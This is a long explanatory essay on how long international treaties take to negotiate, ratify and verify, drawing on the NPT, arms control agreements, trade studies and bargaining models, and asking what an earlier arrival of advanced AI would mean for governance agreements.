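# Treaty and diplomatic timelines compared with the pace of AI

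## The stages of an agreement and how its duration is measured

International agreements that limit dangerous technologies have mostly taken years to conclude. Governments have to accept that a problem deserves talks, write a text, get their parliaments to approve it and often set up a way to check on one another. Frontier AI systems, the most capable models of their day, change within months. If advanced AI (roughly, systems that match skilled people at most intellectual work) came some months sooner than governments had planned for, what would its international governance lose?

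A half-year's delay in reaching an agreement on AI could matter a great deal or very little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to stand in for human researchers would drive a century of technological progress in a decade, and that some remedies, including agreements to share power, are feasible only if work on them starts before that acceleration. But if a treaty takes eight years and the capability it addresses is due in three, another half-year may hardly matter. Choosing between these answers requires knowing how long agreements take, and that figure depends heavily on which events are counted as the start and the end.

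### From a first complaint to a first inspection

An agreement begins when someone, usually a government, raises the issue in a speech or draft resolution. Other governments can ignore the proposal or dislike its terms. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, Canada, France, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed a pledge in August 1957 not to transfer or accept nuclear weapons, except for self-defence. The Soviet Union objected that this exception would let an aggressor judge its own actions, and it wanted the agreement to include a ban on stationing nuclear weapons in foreign countries.

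Next comes the mandate, the formal decision that authorises a body to discuss or negotiate, usually with a scope and an end date. The body's members make that decision, or a parent organisation such as the United Nations General Assembly makes it for them. Talks can fail at this stage, before any drafting begins. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* records that in November 2012 the organisers of a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction postponed it because the region's states did not all agree on an agenda. This stage is easier when states can decide by vote. In October 2016 a General Assembly committee voted 123 to 38 for negotiations on a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and negotiators had a final text just over eight months later. The five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers oppose that treaty,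 and their absence from the negotiations probably helped, because they would have been the hardest bargainers.

In the negotiation itself, diplomats trade drafts under instructions from their capitals, while ministries, allies and industries at home press for changes. It ends with adoption, the point at which negotiators accept a final text. The default rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty that governs how states make treaties, is a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. Negotiators can also choose consensus, and then a handful of governments can sink a text on the last day. Three did so in May 2015, when the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada refused the draft final document of an NPT review conference after nearly four weeks of talks. (That document was a conference report and no treaty, but consensus works the same way for both.)

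Heads of state, heads of government, foreign ministers or envoys with written authority then sign the treaty. A signature normally does not yet bind the state to the treaty's terms, but in the meantime the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

A state must ratify a treaty to be bound by it. Ratification is the state's formal consent, usually given after domestic approval, and the two are separate acts. A parliament may have to approve the treaty, and the government must then deposit a signed instrument with the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's records. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) explains that domestic approval alone is not enough to bind a state internationally, and that there is generally no time limit for ratifying after signature. A state also has no duty to ratify. It may want to review what its delegates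 signed, it may need new laws first, or its legislature may refuse.

This stage alone can last for years. Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, studied 61 environmental treaties from 1972 onwards and found that European states took 4.2 years on average to accept them, with national averages between 3.0 and 6.5 years. An earlier study she cites found 5.8 years for 33 international environmental agreements over seven decades. Both samples contain only treaties that eventually entered into force. Korula left out the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, for example, because it had not yet done so in June 1992. The expected wait for a newly signed treaty, which may never enter into force, must therefore be longer than her average.

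Entry into force is the date on which a treaty begins to bind the states that have ratified it. The treaty's final clauses set the condition, which can be easy or nearly impossible to meet. The 1967 protocol on refugees required six states to join. The statute of the International Criminal Court required sixty, plus a wait of about two months. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty requires ratification by every state listed in its annex, so any one of them can block it. It opened for signature in September 1996 and had still not entered into force in May 2025, when the listed states that had not ratified it included China, India, Pakistan and the United States. To avoid such waits, some treaties allow provisional application, in which a willing state carries out the obligations before completing its own procedures, though it can normally stop at any time.

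In the last stage, the verification regime starts operating, if the agreement has one. It consists of the inspections, monitoring equipment, data exchanges and institutions that the parties use to check compliance. An international agency or the parties' own inspectors carry out the verification, and a lack of access, money or suitable instruments can delay them well after the treaty binds all parties.

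The stages overlap. Some states ratify while others are still deciding whether to sign, and latecomers may join decades after the agreement enters into force.

### One treaty, measured from different dates

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT, commits states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and states with them not to pass them on. Its history is well documented, but the treaty took either ten months or more than eight years, depending on which dates are used.

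Ireland first proposed a General Assembly resolution against the further spread of nuclear weapons in October 1958. On 4 December 1961 the Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution that called on states to conclude an agreement. The United States submitted a draft treaty to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the negotiating body in Geneva, on 17 August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed with its own on 24 September.

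The two drafts were far apart because the United States and its allies were discussing a multilateral NATO nuclear force, which the Soviet Union saw as a way to give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of State calls this dispute the principal stumbling block for three years. In the autumn of 1966, the American and Soviet co-chairmen of the committee began private talks, and by the end of the year they had tentatively agreed on the treaty's central provisions. After Washington had consulted its allies at length, the two powers submitted identical drafts on 24 August 1967. The General Assembly commended a revised text on 12 June 1968, and the treaty opened for signature on 1 July.

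It entered into force on 5 March 1970. Subtracting the dates, and rounding to the nearest month, gives these durations:

| Clock starts at | To identical drafts, August 1967 | To signature, July 1968 | To entry into force, March 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish resolution, December 1961 | 5 years 9 months | 6 years 7 months | 8 years 3 months |
| First American draft, August 1965 | 2 years | 2 years 10 months | 4 years 7 months |
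| Identical drafts, August 1967 | – | 10 months | 2 years 6 months |
| Signature, July 1968 | – | – | 1 year 8 months |

The 1961 resolution was hardly a mandate in the sense above, because it urged states to reach an agreement without appointing a body to write one or setting a date. There is still a fair case for counting from 1961. The treaty's preamble, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, refers to General Assembly resolutions calling for such an agreement, and the ideas in the Irish text formed the basis of the final treaty. But if raising the issue is enough to start the count, it could also start with Ireland's first attempt in 1958, which would make the total more than eleven years.

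Measuring from the drafts of 1965 counts only the time when there was a text to argue about, although for much of that time the arguments were about NATO and the text progressed little. The core bargain seems to have taken a few months once the two powers talked privately, but getting to those talks took years.

Counting from the identical drafts of 1967 gives the shortest figure for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, ten months. Using that figure as an estimate for an AI treaty assumes that the leading AI powers have already agreed on a draft. Even with the United States and the Soviet Union in agreement, negotiators revised the text repeatedly, and the version that reached the General Assembly's First Committee on 31 May 1968 was the seventh. States without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their civil nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and in December 1967 the United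 States offered to open its own civilian facilities to inspection to reassure them.

The choice of end date matters as much as the choice of start date. President Johnson sent the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the Senate eight days after signature, but Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 and the Senate adjourned without a vote. It consented in March 1969, after President Nixon asked again, and the United States deposited its ratification a year later. To enter into force, the treaty needed ratification by the three depositary governments (American, British and Soviet) and forty other states, and it started with 46 parties. China and France, two of the five states with the most to restrain, were already nuclear powers but acceded only in 1992, about thirty years after the Irish resolution.

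The duration is longer still if it is measured to the start of verification. In December 1967 the United States offered to accept inspections, but its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency did not take effect until December 1980, thirteen years later. That agreement was a concession by a state that already had nuclear weapons, so it is a poor measure of when inspections began elsewhere. Still, the date a treaty enters into force can give a false idea of when inspections start.

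### Agreements that skip stages

Many agreements between governments do not go through all these stages. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a guide for the United States Congress, distinguishes three forms by what American law requires. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate before the president can ratify it. An executive agreement also binds the country under international law, but the president enters into it without that Senate vote. A non-binding instrument creates no legal obligation, though breaking it may have political consequences. International lawyers use "treaty" for any binding agreement, so a treaty under international law can be an executive agreement under American law. The United States makes most of its international commitments outside the Senate procedure.

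A political declaration, such as a statement that governments issue at the end of a summit, is non-binding. Somebody still has to raise the issue and negotiate the wording, but there is no ratification or entry into force. Any effect it has begins on the day it is announced.

A communication channel is a standing line between governments for warnings and questions, particularly during an incident. It can be set up under any of these forms of agreement. It requires named officials, secure equipment and some understanding of when to use it. Because it doesn't limit anyone's conduct, governments have much less to negotiate and little to verify.

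Agreements that are reached faster may be less durable. Iran and six powers concluded a nuclear deal in July 2015 as a set of political commitments, and the United States announced its withdrawal in May 2018. Senate approval does not prevent withdrawal, however. The United States also withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the Senate had approved, in August 2019, although that treaty had lasted three decades.

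### Terms for comparing diplomacy with AI progress

Whether diplomacy loses time when AI arrives earlier depends first on how the diplomats' dates are set. A *calendar-time process*, such as an annual summit or a two-year mandate, keeps the same dates when AI progress speeds up. The NPT's review conferences, due every five years, are another example. An *event-triggered process* starts when something happens, such as an AI incident, so it moves earlier if AI progress does. For example, the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in 1991 led governments to strengthen international inspections.

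The new model agreement that came out of the Iraqi discovery dates from May 1997, six years after the discovery. The discovery prompted an early start, but the work then moved at the usual pace of diplomacy.

The *margin* is the number of months from the date an agreement begins to work to the date the AI capability it addresses arrives. For an agreement that works from January 2030, the margin is 18 months if the capability arrives in July 2031 and minus six months if it arrives in July 2029. The date an agreement begins to work can be hard to fix, as with the NPT's several end dates, because a ban that nobody can yet check may or may not count as working.

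Researchers often track AI progress with the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50 percent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The *doubling time* is how long a quantity like this takes to double. With a hypothetical doubling time of six months, a two-hour horizon would grow to eight hours in a year.

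"AI comes earlier" can mean either a shift or a speed-up. In a *shift*, every AI milestone arrives the same number of months earlier. For example, systems due in March and September 2029 arrive in January and July instead. They are still six months apart, and doubling times do not change. In a *speed-up*, the intervals between milestones all shrink by the same factor. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up. At that rate, about 82 years of technical change would occur in the eight years and three months between the Irish resolution and the NPT's entry into force.

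The difference matters when AI develops faster than expected. Suppose an alarming AI incident is due in month 12 and a dangerous capability in month 24. One agreement follows a fixed calendar and is due to start working in month 21. Another would take nine months to arrange after the incident, so it would also be ready in month 21, and both have a margin of three months. If the incident and the capability both come six months earlier, the calendar-time agreement is three months late, while the event-triggered one is ready in month 15 and keeps its margin. If AI development instead speeds up by a factor of two, the incident comes in month 6 and the capability in month 12. The calendar-time agreement is then nine months late, and the event-triggered one is three months late because the diplomats still need nine months to arrange it.

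## Why negotiations take time: bargaining models and statistical tests

The nine months in the last example were an assumption, and actual negotiating times vary widely. India and Sri Lanka signed a trade agreement in 1998 after 26 days of talks, while Australia and South Korea negotiated theirs for almost 14 years (Lechner and Wüthrich 2016, *Seal the Deal?*). Writing the text seems unlikely to explain much of that difference. Another explanation, from bargaining theory, is that governments delay because waiting can win them better terms. If so, the time an AI agreement takes depends partly on what its parties stand to gain by waiting, which could change as advanced AI gets closer.

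### Holding out for better terms

No world police force makes governments keep their agreements, so political scientists long concentrated on how states could sustain a deal at all. Their usual model was the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. In a single round, each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if both comply. When the sides expect to play many rounds, each can answer cheating today with cheating tomorrow, so complying can become worthwhile. Compliance is easier to sustain when the sides care more about their future dealings, which political scientists describe as a longer "shadow of the future".

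Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, added an earlier phase in which states bargain over the terms of a deal. They usually disagree about which deal to choose. Once they have chosen, they play the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma under those terms. A long shadow of the future still helps in this second phase, but it makes agreement harder to reach in the first, because the parties will live with the terms for longer and each therefore has more to gain by holding out.

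A government has reason to hold out longer for better terms when the agreement will last longer. Suppose that waiting for the other side to give in would get a government terms worth one extra unit a month, and that it loses 4 units for every month without an agreement. Over a five-year agreement, the better terms are worth 60 units, so the government can hold out for up to 15 months before it loses more than it could gain. Over a twenty-year agreement, they are worth 240 units, so it can hold out for up to 60 months. The other government can make the same calculation, so both may hold out at once and both lose from the delay.

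These limits are generous because they assume the other side will certainly give in. A 50 percent chance of success halves them, to 7.5 and 30 months. The example also treats a unit in year twenty as equal to a unit today. If the government discounts future gains and costs at 10 percent a year, the limits fall to about 11 and 24 months. The longer agreement still justifies a longer standoff, but its limit is about twice that of the shorter agreement instead of four times.

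Fearon's argument implies that a treaty with good inspections may take longer to negotiate than one that everyone expects to ignore, because states have more reason to bargain hard over terms they expect to follow.

Fearon thought his mechanism helped to explain costly standoffs in trade and arms control, including the arms competition of the early Cold War, which the older theory had trouble with. His evidence was a few cases, but Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, tested the idea on a random sample of agreements from different issue areas. If Fearon is right, agreements with a finite duration provision, a clause that sets an end date, should be quicker to negotiate. They found that the bargaining phase was twice as long for agreements without such a clause as for agreements that had one or were short-term for other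 reasons.

The random sample is a strength, since researchers who pick famous negotiations tend to pick long ones. But governments chose which agreements had end dates, and they did not choose at random. They may put end dates mainly on routine deals that would have been quick anyway, and leave them out of agreements on borders or disarmament, which are hard for other reasons. A party might also accept an end date late in the talks, as the concession that closes them. So the result fits Fearon's theory, but adding an end date to a difficult treaty would not necessarily halve the time it takes to negotiate. Bearce and colleagues suggest that negotiators use end dates when they want a quick agreement more than a durable one.

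That trade may suit AI better than most other subjects. An agreement that sets technical limits on AI systems would need revision within a few years anyway, so its parties would lose little by giving it an end date. Faster AI progress could also increase the losses from delay. If each month without an agreement means a loss of 8 units instead of 4, the limits in the undiscounted example fall from 15 and 60 months to 7.5 and 30.

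There is also an effect in the other direction. A government that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent may treat even a short agreement as if it would last forever, which gives it a strong reason to hold out for better terms. Fearon's model does not determine which effect is larger.

### Why unanimity causes delay

Many international bodies, including the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, decide by consensus, which gives every participant a veto. The standard theory of bargaining among many parties does not predict that vetoes cause delay. In the model that Baron and Ferejohn published in 1989, a randomly chosen player proposes how to divide a prize, and the others vote. If the proposal fails, they hold another round, when the prize is worth slightly less to everyone because they have had to wait. The players foresee this and agree in the first round, however many players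 there are and whether the rule is unanimity or majority.

This is hard to reconcile with the Doha Round, the world trade talks that began in 2001 and had not produced a comprehensive agreement by 2020. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2020), a Heidelberg discussion paper, makes one change to the standard model by letting every player try, before each round, to commit to rejecting any offer below a minimum it has set. A minister who tells parliament that she will never accept foreign inspectors in the country's data centres is attempting a similar commitment.

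In the model, each commitment holds with probability ρ. Otherwise the player has a "loophole" and can accept any offer. The proposer always has a loophole. Before the proposer makes an offer, everyone can see whose commitments have held.

With three players and a unanimity rule, each player can try to commit to the share

x = 1 − 2δv

Here v is what a player expects to get from the game at the start of a round, and δ, a number below one, discounts for a delay of one round. A player who lets the round fail can therefore expect δv. A player who demands x leaves each of the other two δv and takes the rest. The proposer can satisfy one such demand but not two. If both of the other players' commitments hold, with probability ρ², the round fails and the players start again.

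To prevent this failure, a player would have to ask for less. But when the other commitment also holds, the proposer has only δv left to offer, and the player gets that much from failure anyway. The aggressive demands are therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing its demand alone.

The delay grows quickly with the number of players. In the most aggressive equilibrium, a round succeeds only if at most one of the responding players' commitments holds. If each commitment has a 40 percent chance of holding, the paper's formula gives an average of 1.2 rounds for three players, 2.1 for five and 14 for ten. Whenever that chance is below one half, the most aggressive equilibrium is the only one in which all players behave alike.

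Surprisingly, firmer commitments can make a deal easier to reach. Players could then make modest demands that total no more than the prize, which allows a deal even if every commitment holds. But if one player's commitment fails, that frees part of the prize and rewards anyone who demanded more. With many players, such a failure becomes likely, and this equilibrium of modest demands breaks down. Among ten players, it survives only if each commitment has at least a 92 percent chance of holding.

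Majority rule removes the delay. The proposer no longer needs every vote, so it seeks the votes of the players with the lowest minimums, and a player with a high minimum risks getting nothing. Each player therefore has a reason to set a slightly lower minimum than the others, and this undercutting continues until nobody commits to a minimum at all. The result holds for every rule short of unanimity, even a rule that requires all but one of the players to agree.

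The time between sessions also matters, because after a failed round the parties have to wait for the next session, which may be a year away. Long gaps also affect how the parties behave. Miettinen and Vanberg assume that a commitment can fail at any moment, at a constant rate, so it is less likely to survive a long gap than a short one. Suppose ten governments make commitments that last a year on average. With annual sessions, a commitment has a 37 percent chance of surviving from one session to the next. Only the most aggressive equilibrium remains, and agreement takes ten sessions on average. With monthly sessions, the chance is 92 percent, which is just high enough to make an immediate deal possible but doesn't guarantee one, because the aggressive equilibria still exist.

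By this standard, diplomatic calendars are slow. The United Nations climate conference meets once a year, and the Doha Round had nine comprehensive meetings in its first two decades. An annual AI summit that tried to negotiate binding rules would also be slow, unless officials did most of the bargaining between summits.

Miettinen and Vanberg did not test the model statistically, but they consider its predictions broadly consistent with the troubles of the European Union, the climate talks and the World Trade Organization (WTO), where a single member's objection made negotiators miss a December 2002 deadline on patents and public health. The model's players are identical, know everything relevant about one another and divide a prize of fixed size. The last assumption matters for AI because the stakes of an AI agreement could change a great deal during the talks. The paper cites earlier work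 by Eraslan and Merlo in which the prize changes from round to round. In that work, unanimity is always efficient, while majority rule can be inefficient because a proposer may win just enough votes for a poor early deal. A slower rule might therefore sometimes produce a better AI agreement.

A bigger difficulty is that in the model the result binds every player, including those who voted against it, whereas a treaty does not bind a state that refuses to ratify it. States could adopt an AI treaty by majority over American or Chinese objections, but it would not restrict developers in the objecting country. Voting therefore saves time on adopting a treaty, but probably saves much less on reaching one that covers the leading AI powers. If the United States and China negotiate alone, neither can outvote the other.

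### How long negotiations took

Researchers have had little data to test these theories across many negotiations. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, complained that systematic evidence was seriously lacking. They assembled a dataset of 170 agreements across several issue areas, recording for each how long the negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

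Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, analysed 168 multilateral agreements. She found that when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal, negotiations were longer for security agreements and shorter for all others. Governments may welcome an outside draft on fisheries or customs forms but distrust one on weapons. Negotiations on AI could follow either pattern, depending on whether governments regard AI mainly as a question of product safety or of national security.

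Trade agreements are much easier to study, because there are many of them and governments report them to the WTO. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose (2012) studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news archives for the dates when governments announced that talks would begin and when they announced a deal. The gap between the two averaged 28 months but varied widely.

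To see what lengthens the talks, they estimated a *hazard rate*, which is the chance per unit of time that something happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazard rate of a deal is 4 percent, then out of every 100 negotiations still running, about four will conclude in the coming month. Moser and Rose used the Cox model, a standard method from medical statistics, which has the form

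h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

In this formula, h(t) is the hazard rate at time t after the start and h₀(t) is a baseline that all negotiations share. The x's are features of a negotiation, such as the number of parties, and the β's measure how strongly each feature raises or lowers the rate. The researchers do not have to assume in advance whether talks become more or less likely to conclude as they continue.

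The number of parties had a large effect. Its coefficient is −0.642 on a logarithmic scale, which means that doubling the number of parties is associated with a 36 percent lower hazard rate. For example, a 4 percent monthly chance of a deal would fall to about 2.6 percent. Going from two parties to ten lowers the rate by almost two thirds. Having parties from more than one region was associated with a further reduction of about half.

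Richer countries and countries that trade more finished negotiating sooner. A doubling of average income per head was associated with a hazard rate of finishing about 19 percent higher, and a doubling of trade relative to the size of the economy with a rate about 50 percent higher. The members' average population, how much they already exported to one another, and whether the United States or the European Union took part made no measurable difference.

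This agrees with the unanimity model on the number of parties, although the study did not test that model. Moser and Rose also point to the global trade rounds. The first, in 1947, had 23 participants and took six months, while the Uruguay Round of 1986 to 1994 had 123 and took 91 months. The rounds in between fit the pattern less closely. The Torquay round of 1950 had 38 participants and took seven months, while the Dillon Round a decade later had only 26 and took 22 months. The subjects under negotiation also changed from round to round, so the number of participants cannot fully explain how long each round took.

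Lechner and Wüthrich looked at the contents of the agreements. They used a larger sample of 198 trade negotiations since 1990 and counted the days from the start of talks to signature. The median was about 645 days, or 21 months. A few very long negotiations raised the mean to 912 days, or 30 months.

For each country, they checked which of 152 possible provisions it had accepted in an earlier agreement. The provisions covered seven areas, including services, investment, intellectual property and product standards. They then calculated how much of a new agreement was new to its members, which they call its relative scope. A relative scope of 0.5 means that members, on average, had to go beyond their earlier commitments on half of the provisions.

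In the 2018 version of the study, an increase of 0.1 in relative scope was associated with 279 more days of negotiation, but only among democracies. Lechner and Wüthrich argue that voters are wary of unfamiliar commitments and can punish the leaders who make them. Intellectual property, investment and services delayed talks the most. Escape clauses, which let a member suspend some of its obligations, were associated with shorter talks. This fits the idea that flexibility, like an end date in Fearon's theory, lowers the stakes of a bad bargain.

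Differences between the parties' starting positions are a less certain cause of delay. In the 2018 version, partners with completely different earlier agreements negotiated 145 days longer than partners with an average difference. In the 2016 draft, the same factor affected whether countries started talks, but its effect on the length of the talks was too weak to distinguish from chance. The draft also estimates that each additional member added about 2 percent to the duration, much less than Moser and Rose's figures would suggest.

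Nearly every commitment in a treaty on advanced AI would be new to its parties, so this evidence suggests long talks, at least for the democracies among them. But multiplying 279 days by the number of new commitments would not give a reliable estimate. The average relative scope in the sample was 0.14 and the highest was 0.62, so an AI treaty would lie far outside the range of the data. The effect also disappeared among less democratic partners, and no sample of trade agreements shows what happens when the United States and China negotiate limits on a technology both consider strategic.

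### From adopted text to ratification

After adoption the parties start another clock, and it usually runs for longer. Korula's figure for European states and environmental treaties was 4.2 years on average. Mazzega (2024), in *Environmental ratification moves*, collected the dates for 51 environmental treaties adopted between 1958 and 2018 and for all the states that had signed or ratified them by October 2023:

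| Interval | Number of cases | Median | Mean | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption to a state's signature | 2,891 | 35 days | 1.4 years | 48.6 years |
| A state's signature to its ratification | 2,483 | 2.7 years | 3.8 years | 40.4 years |
| Adoption to a state's ratification | 4,467 | 5.1 years | 8.1 years | 54.6 years |
| Adoption to entry into force | 49 | 4.4 years | 4.7 years | 17.2 years |

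On average, governments sign treaties quickly and ratify them slowly, but ratification times vary widely between treaties. The median ratification of the Paris Agreement on climate change came 328 days after adoption. For the 1997 convention on the use of international rivers and lakes, the median was 4,812 days, or about 13 years. Governments can evidently ratify within a year when enough of them want to.

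Mazzega's medians cover only states that ratified, whereas hazard rates also include states that have not yet ratified but still might. In a dataset of 255 environmental treaties that opened for ratification between 1950 and 2000, a given country had a 1.8 percent chance of ratifying a given treaty in the year it opened. The chance was 2.3 percent in each of the next two years, then declined gradually to about 1 percent a year after four years and close to zero after two decades.

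The rates for the first year and the next two imply that about 6 percent of countries had ratified within three years (1 − 0.982 × 0.977 × 0.977 = 0.063). With some 190 countries, that is about 12 ratifications, which matches the dataset's average at that point. After five years the average was 17.

These rates look very low partly because many of the treaties concern a single region, even though they are formally open to all. Most countries have no reason to join an agreement on pollution in the north-east Atlantic, for example. The decline over time could mean that governments lose interest in a treaty as it ages. It could equally mean that the keenest governments ratify early, leaving those that were never likely to join. Under either explanation, a treaty that misses its first wave of ratifications has poor prospects.

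Countries do influence one another's decisions to ratify. In the same dataset, a country's odds of ratifying a treaty in a given year were about a third higher when the share of countries in its region that had ratified was ten percentage points higher. The large powers were slow to ratify or selective. By the end of the period, France and Germany had each ratified 132 of the 255 treaties. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for an AI treaty, had ratified 74 (29 percent) and 50 (20 percent).

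Environmental treaties may be a poor guide to a treaty about security. In *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, Elsig and Milewicz studied 52 treaties on many subjects, adopted between 1990 and 2005 and open to every state, and followed them until 2008. Using a Cox model for 193 states, they found that the hazard rate of ratification was 43 to 45 percent higher for treaties on security and crime than for environmental treaties, and 18 to 19 percent higher than for human rights treaties. The differences were larger for signature, with states more than twice as likely to sign security treaties as environmental ones.

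Elsig and Milewicz were mainly interested in the role of diplomats. Countries with more diplomats at their United Nations missions signed treaties sooner, and each additional diplomat was associated with a 0.8 to 1.9 percent higher hazard rate for signing. Elsig and Milewicz think this is because diplomats grow attached to texts they helped to write. The size of the mission made no difference to ratification. They give the example of a 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, where the number of signatories rose from 42 to 131 in the three months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but ratification was slow in many of the same states.

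For AI diplomacy, this suggests that an alarming incident could speed up the signing of treaties more than it speeds up binding obligations. Parliaments and opposition parties have their own reasons to hesitate, which diplomats' enthusiasm does not remove. A larger diplomatic effort might therefore help least with ratification, the stage that takes longest.

### Failed talks and other gaps in the data

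Most of these studies cover only negotiations that succeeded, so a government opening talks on AI can't use them to estimate the chance that the talks will never finish. Moser and Rose, for example, included only agreements that governments had signed and reported to the WTO. Their average of 28 months therefore excludes the Doha Round, which had already lasted more than 123 months when they wrote.

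Leaving out failures makes negotiations look shorter than they are. If six of ten sets of talks conclude after 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5 and 3 years and four never conclude, a researcher who collects only the finished agreements finds a median of two years. A researcher who also counts the failures finds that it takes two and a half years for half of the ten to conclude. The first researcher would also infer that every negotiation ends within three years, though only 60 percent do.

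A fixed study period also biases the sample toward faster negotiations. A sample that closes in 2009 includes talks that began in 2006 only if they finished within about three years, so it omits slower talks from the later years even if they eventually succeed. Statistical methods can correct for some of this bias. Lechner and Wüthrich modelled which countries start talks, and found that those with similar earlier agreements were more likely to do so. Their model corrects for talks that never began, but their duration data still come from signed agreements.

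The ratification studies handle delay better because their data include states that have not ratified. But they too cover only treaties whose text was adopted, leaving out those that negotiators abandoned. Using the chance of ratification alone would therefore overstate the chance that a proposal made today ever binds anyone.

Dates are another source of error. Moser and Rose count from when governments announce talks, or sometimes a joint preliminary study, until they announce a deal, often weeks or months before signature. Lechner and Wüthrich count until signature. Where news reports gave conflicting dates for an event, they took the earliest. Neither study includes the years a government spends arguing for talks, which were a large part of the total for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

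Economists disagree about how long even well-known negotiations lasted. Moser and Rose's paper lists the Dillon Round at 22 months and the Annecy round of 1949 at four, but a table by other economists, reproduced in Moser and Rose's VoxEU article, lists them at 10 and eight. Dating alone can change a negotiation's measured length by a factor of two, which is as large as the effect that Bearce and colleagues found for end dates.

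Finally, the best numbers come from trade, where governments have advantages that AI negotiators would lack. They have standard texts and experienced ministries, and they rarely need inspectors to find out whether a partner has raised its tariffs. But a trade agreement can cover dozens of industries, while an AI agreement might contain only a few rules. For a treaty that restricts what the leading powers may build, the lack of these advantages probably matters more than the smaller number of rules. Successful trade talks typically take two to two and a half years, so that is an optimistic estimate for negotiating such a treaty, and it excludes ratification and verification.

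## How long arms control agreements took, 1946 to 2026

Arms control is a closer precedent for an AI treaty than trade is, because its negotiators limited technologies that rival powers thought vital to their security. Arms control agreements vary as widely as trade agreements in how long they took. In 2009 and 2010 the United States and Russia negotiated New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in eleven months. The Chemical Weapons Convention took almost thirteen years to negotiate and over four more to enter into force.

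Treaty catalogues, such as those of SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, and the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023), list when states signed a treaty and when it took effect, but they don't systematically record when the talks began. The table below counts from the first official meeting devoted to the agreement. Standing bodies can keep a subject on their agenda for decades, so for treaties negotiated there, the count starts when the body set up a group to prepare the treaty (chemical weapons and the comprehensive test ban) or received a full draft (biological weapons). The totals include breaks in the talks.

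| Agreement | Formal talks began | Signed or opened for signature | Entered into force | Months of talks | Months from signature to force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 31 Oct 1958 | 5 Aug 1963 | 10 Oct 1963 | 57 | 2 |
| SALT I (limits on missiles and missile defences) | 17 Nov 1969 | 26 May 1972 | 3 Oct 1972 | 30 | 4 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 10 Jul 1969 | 10 Apr 1972 | 26 Mar 1975 | 33 | 36 |
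| INF Treaty (ban on intermediate-range missiles) | 30 Nov 1981 | 8 Dec 1987 | 1 Jun 1988 | 72 | 6 |
| START I (cuts in long-range nuclear weapons) | 29 Jun 1982 | 31 Jul 1991 | 5 Dec 1994 | 109 | 40 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17 Mar 1980 | 13 Jan 1993 | 29 Apr 1997 | 154 | 52 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Jan 1994 | 24 Sep 1996 | not in force | 32 | over 360 |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | 3 Oct 1996 | 3 Dec 1997 | 1 Mar 1999 | 14 | 15 |
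| New START | 19 May 2009 | 8 Apr 2010 | 5 Feb 2011 | 11 | 10 |

The talks lasted a median of 33 months, not much longer than successful trade talks. The median time from the first meeting to entry into force is 69 months, or nearly six years, if the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, is counted as the slowest.

Other start dates are defensible. The National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)* dates efforts to end nuclear tests from May 1955, in a United Nations subcommittee on disarmament, which means the Limited Test Ban Treaty took eight years. NTI, a Washington research organisation, says the START I talks began in May 1982 instead of June, a trivial difference.

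The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most possible start dates. Walker (2022), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making*, counts some twenty years of discussions and negotiations from 1972, while UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, counts twelve. According to a 1992 working paper of the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that wrote the convention, governments had discussed a ban since 1961 but had negotiated under a formal mandate only since 1983.

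### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet bomb

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons isn't in the table because it produced no agreement. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly, in its first resolution, created a commission to propose controls on atomic energy. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented the commission with a plan under which an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and would license and inspect the rest. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

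Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order, in which states would ban and destroy the weapons first and work out the controls afterwards. Each order suited the government that proposed it. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs while inspectors surveyed Soviet mines and factories. The United States would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own bomb.

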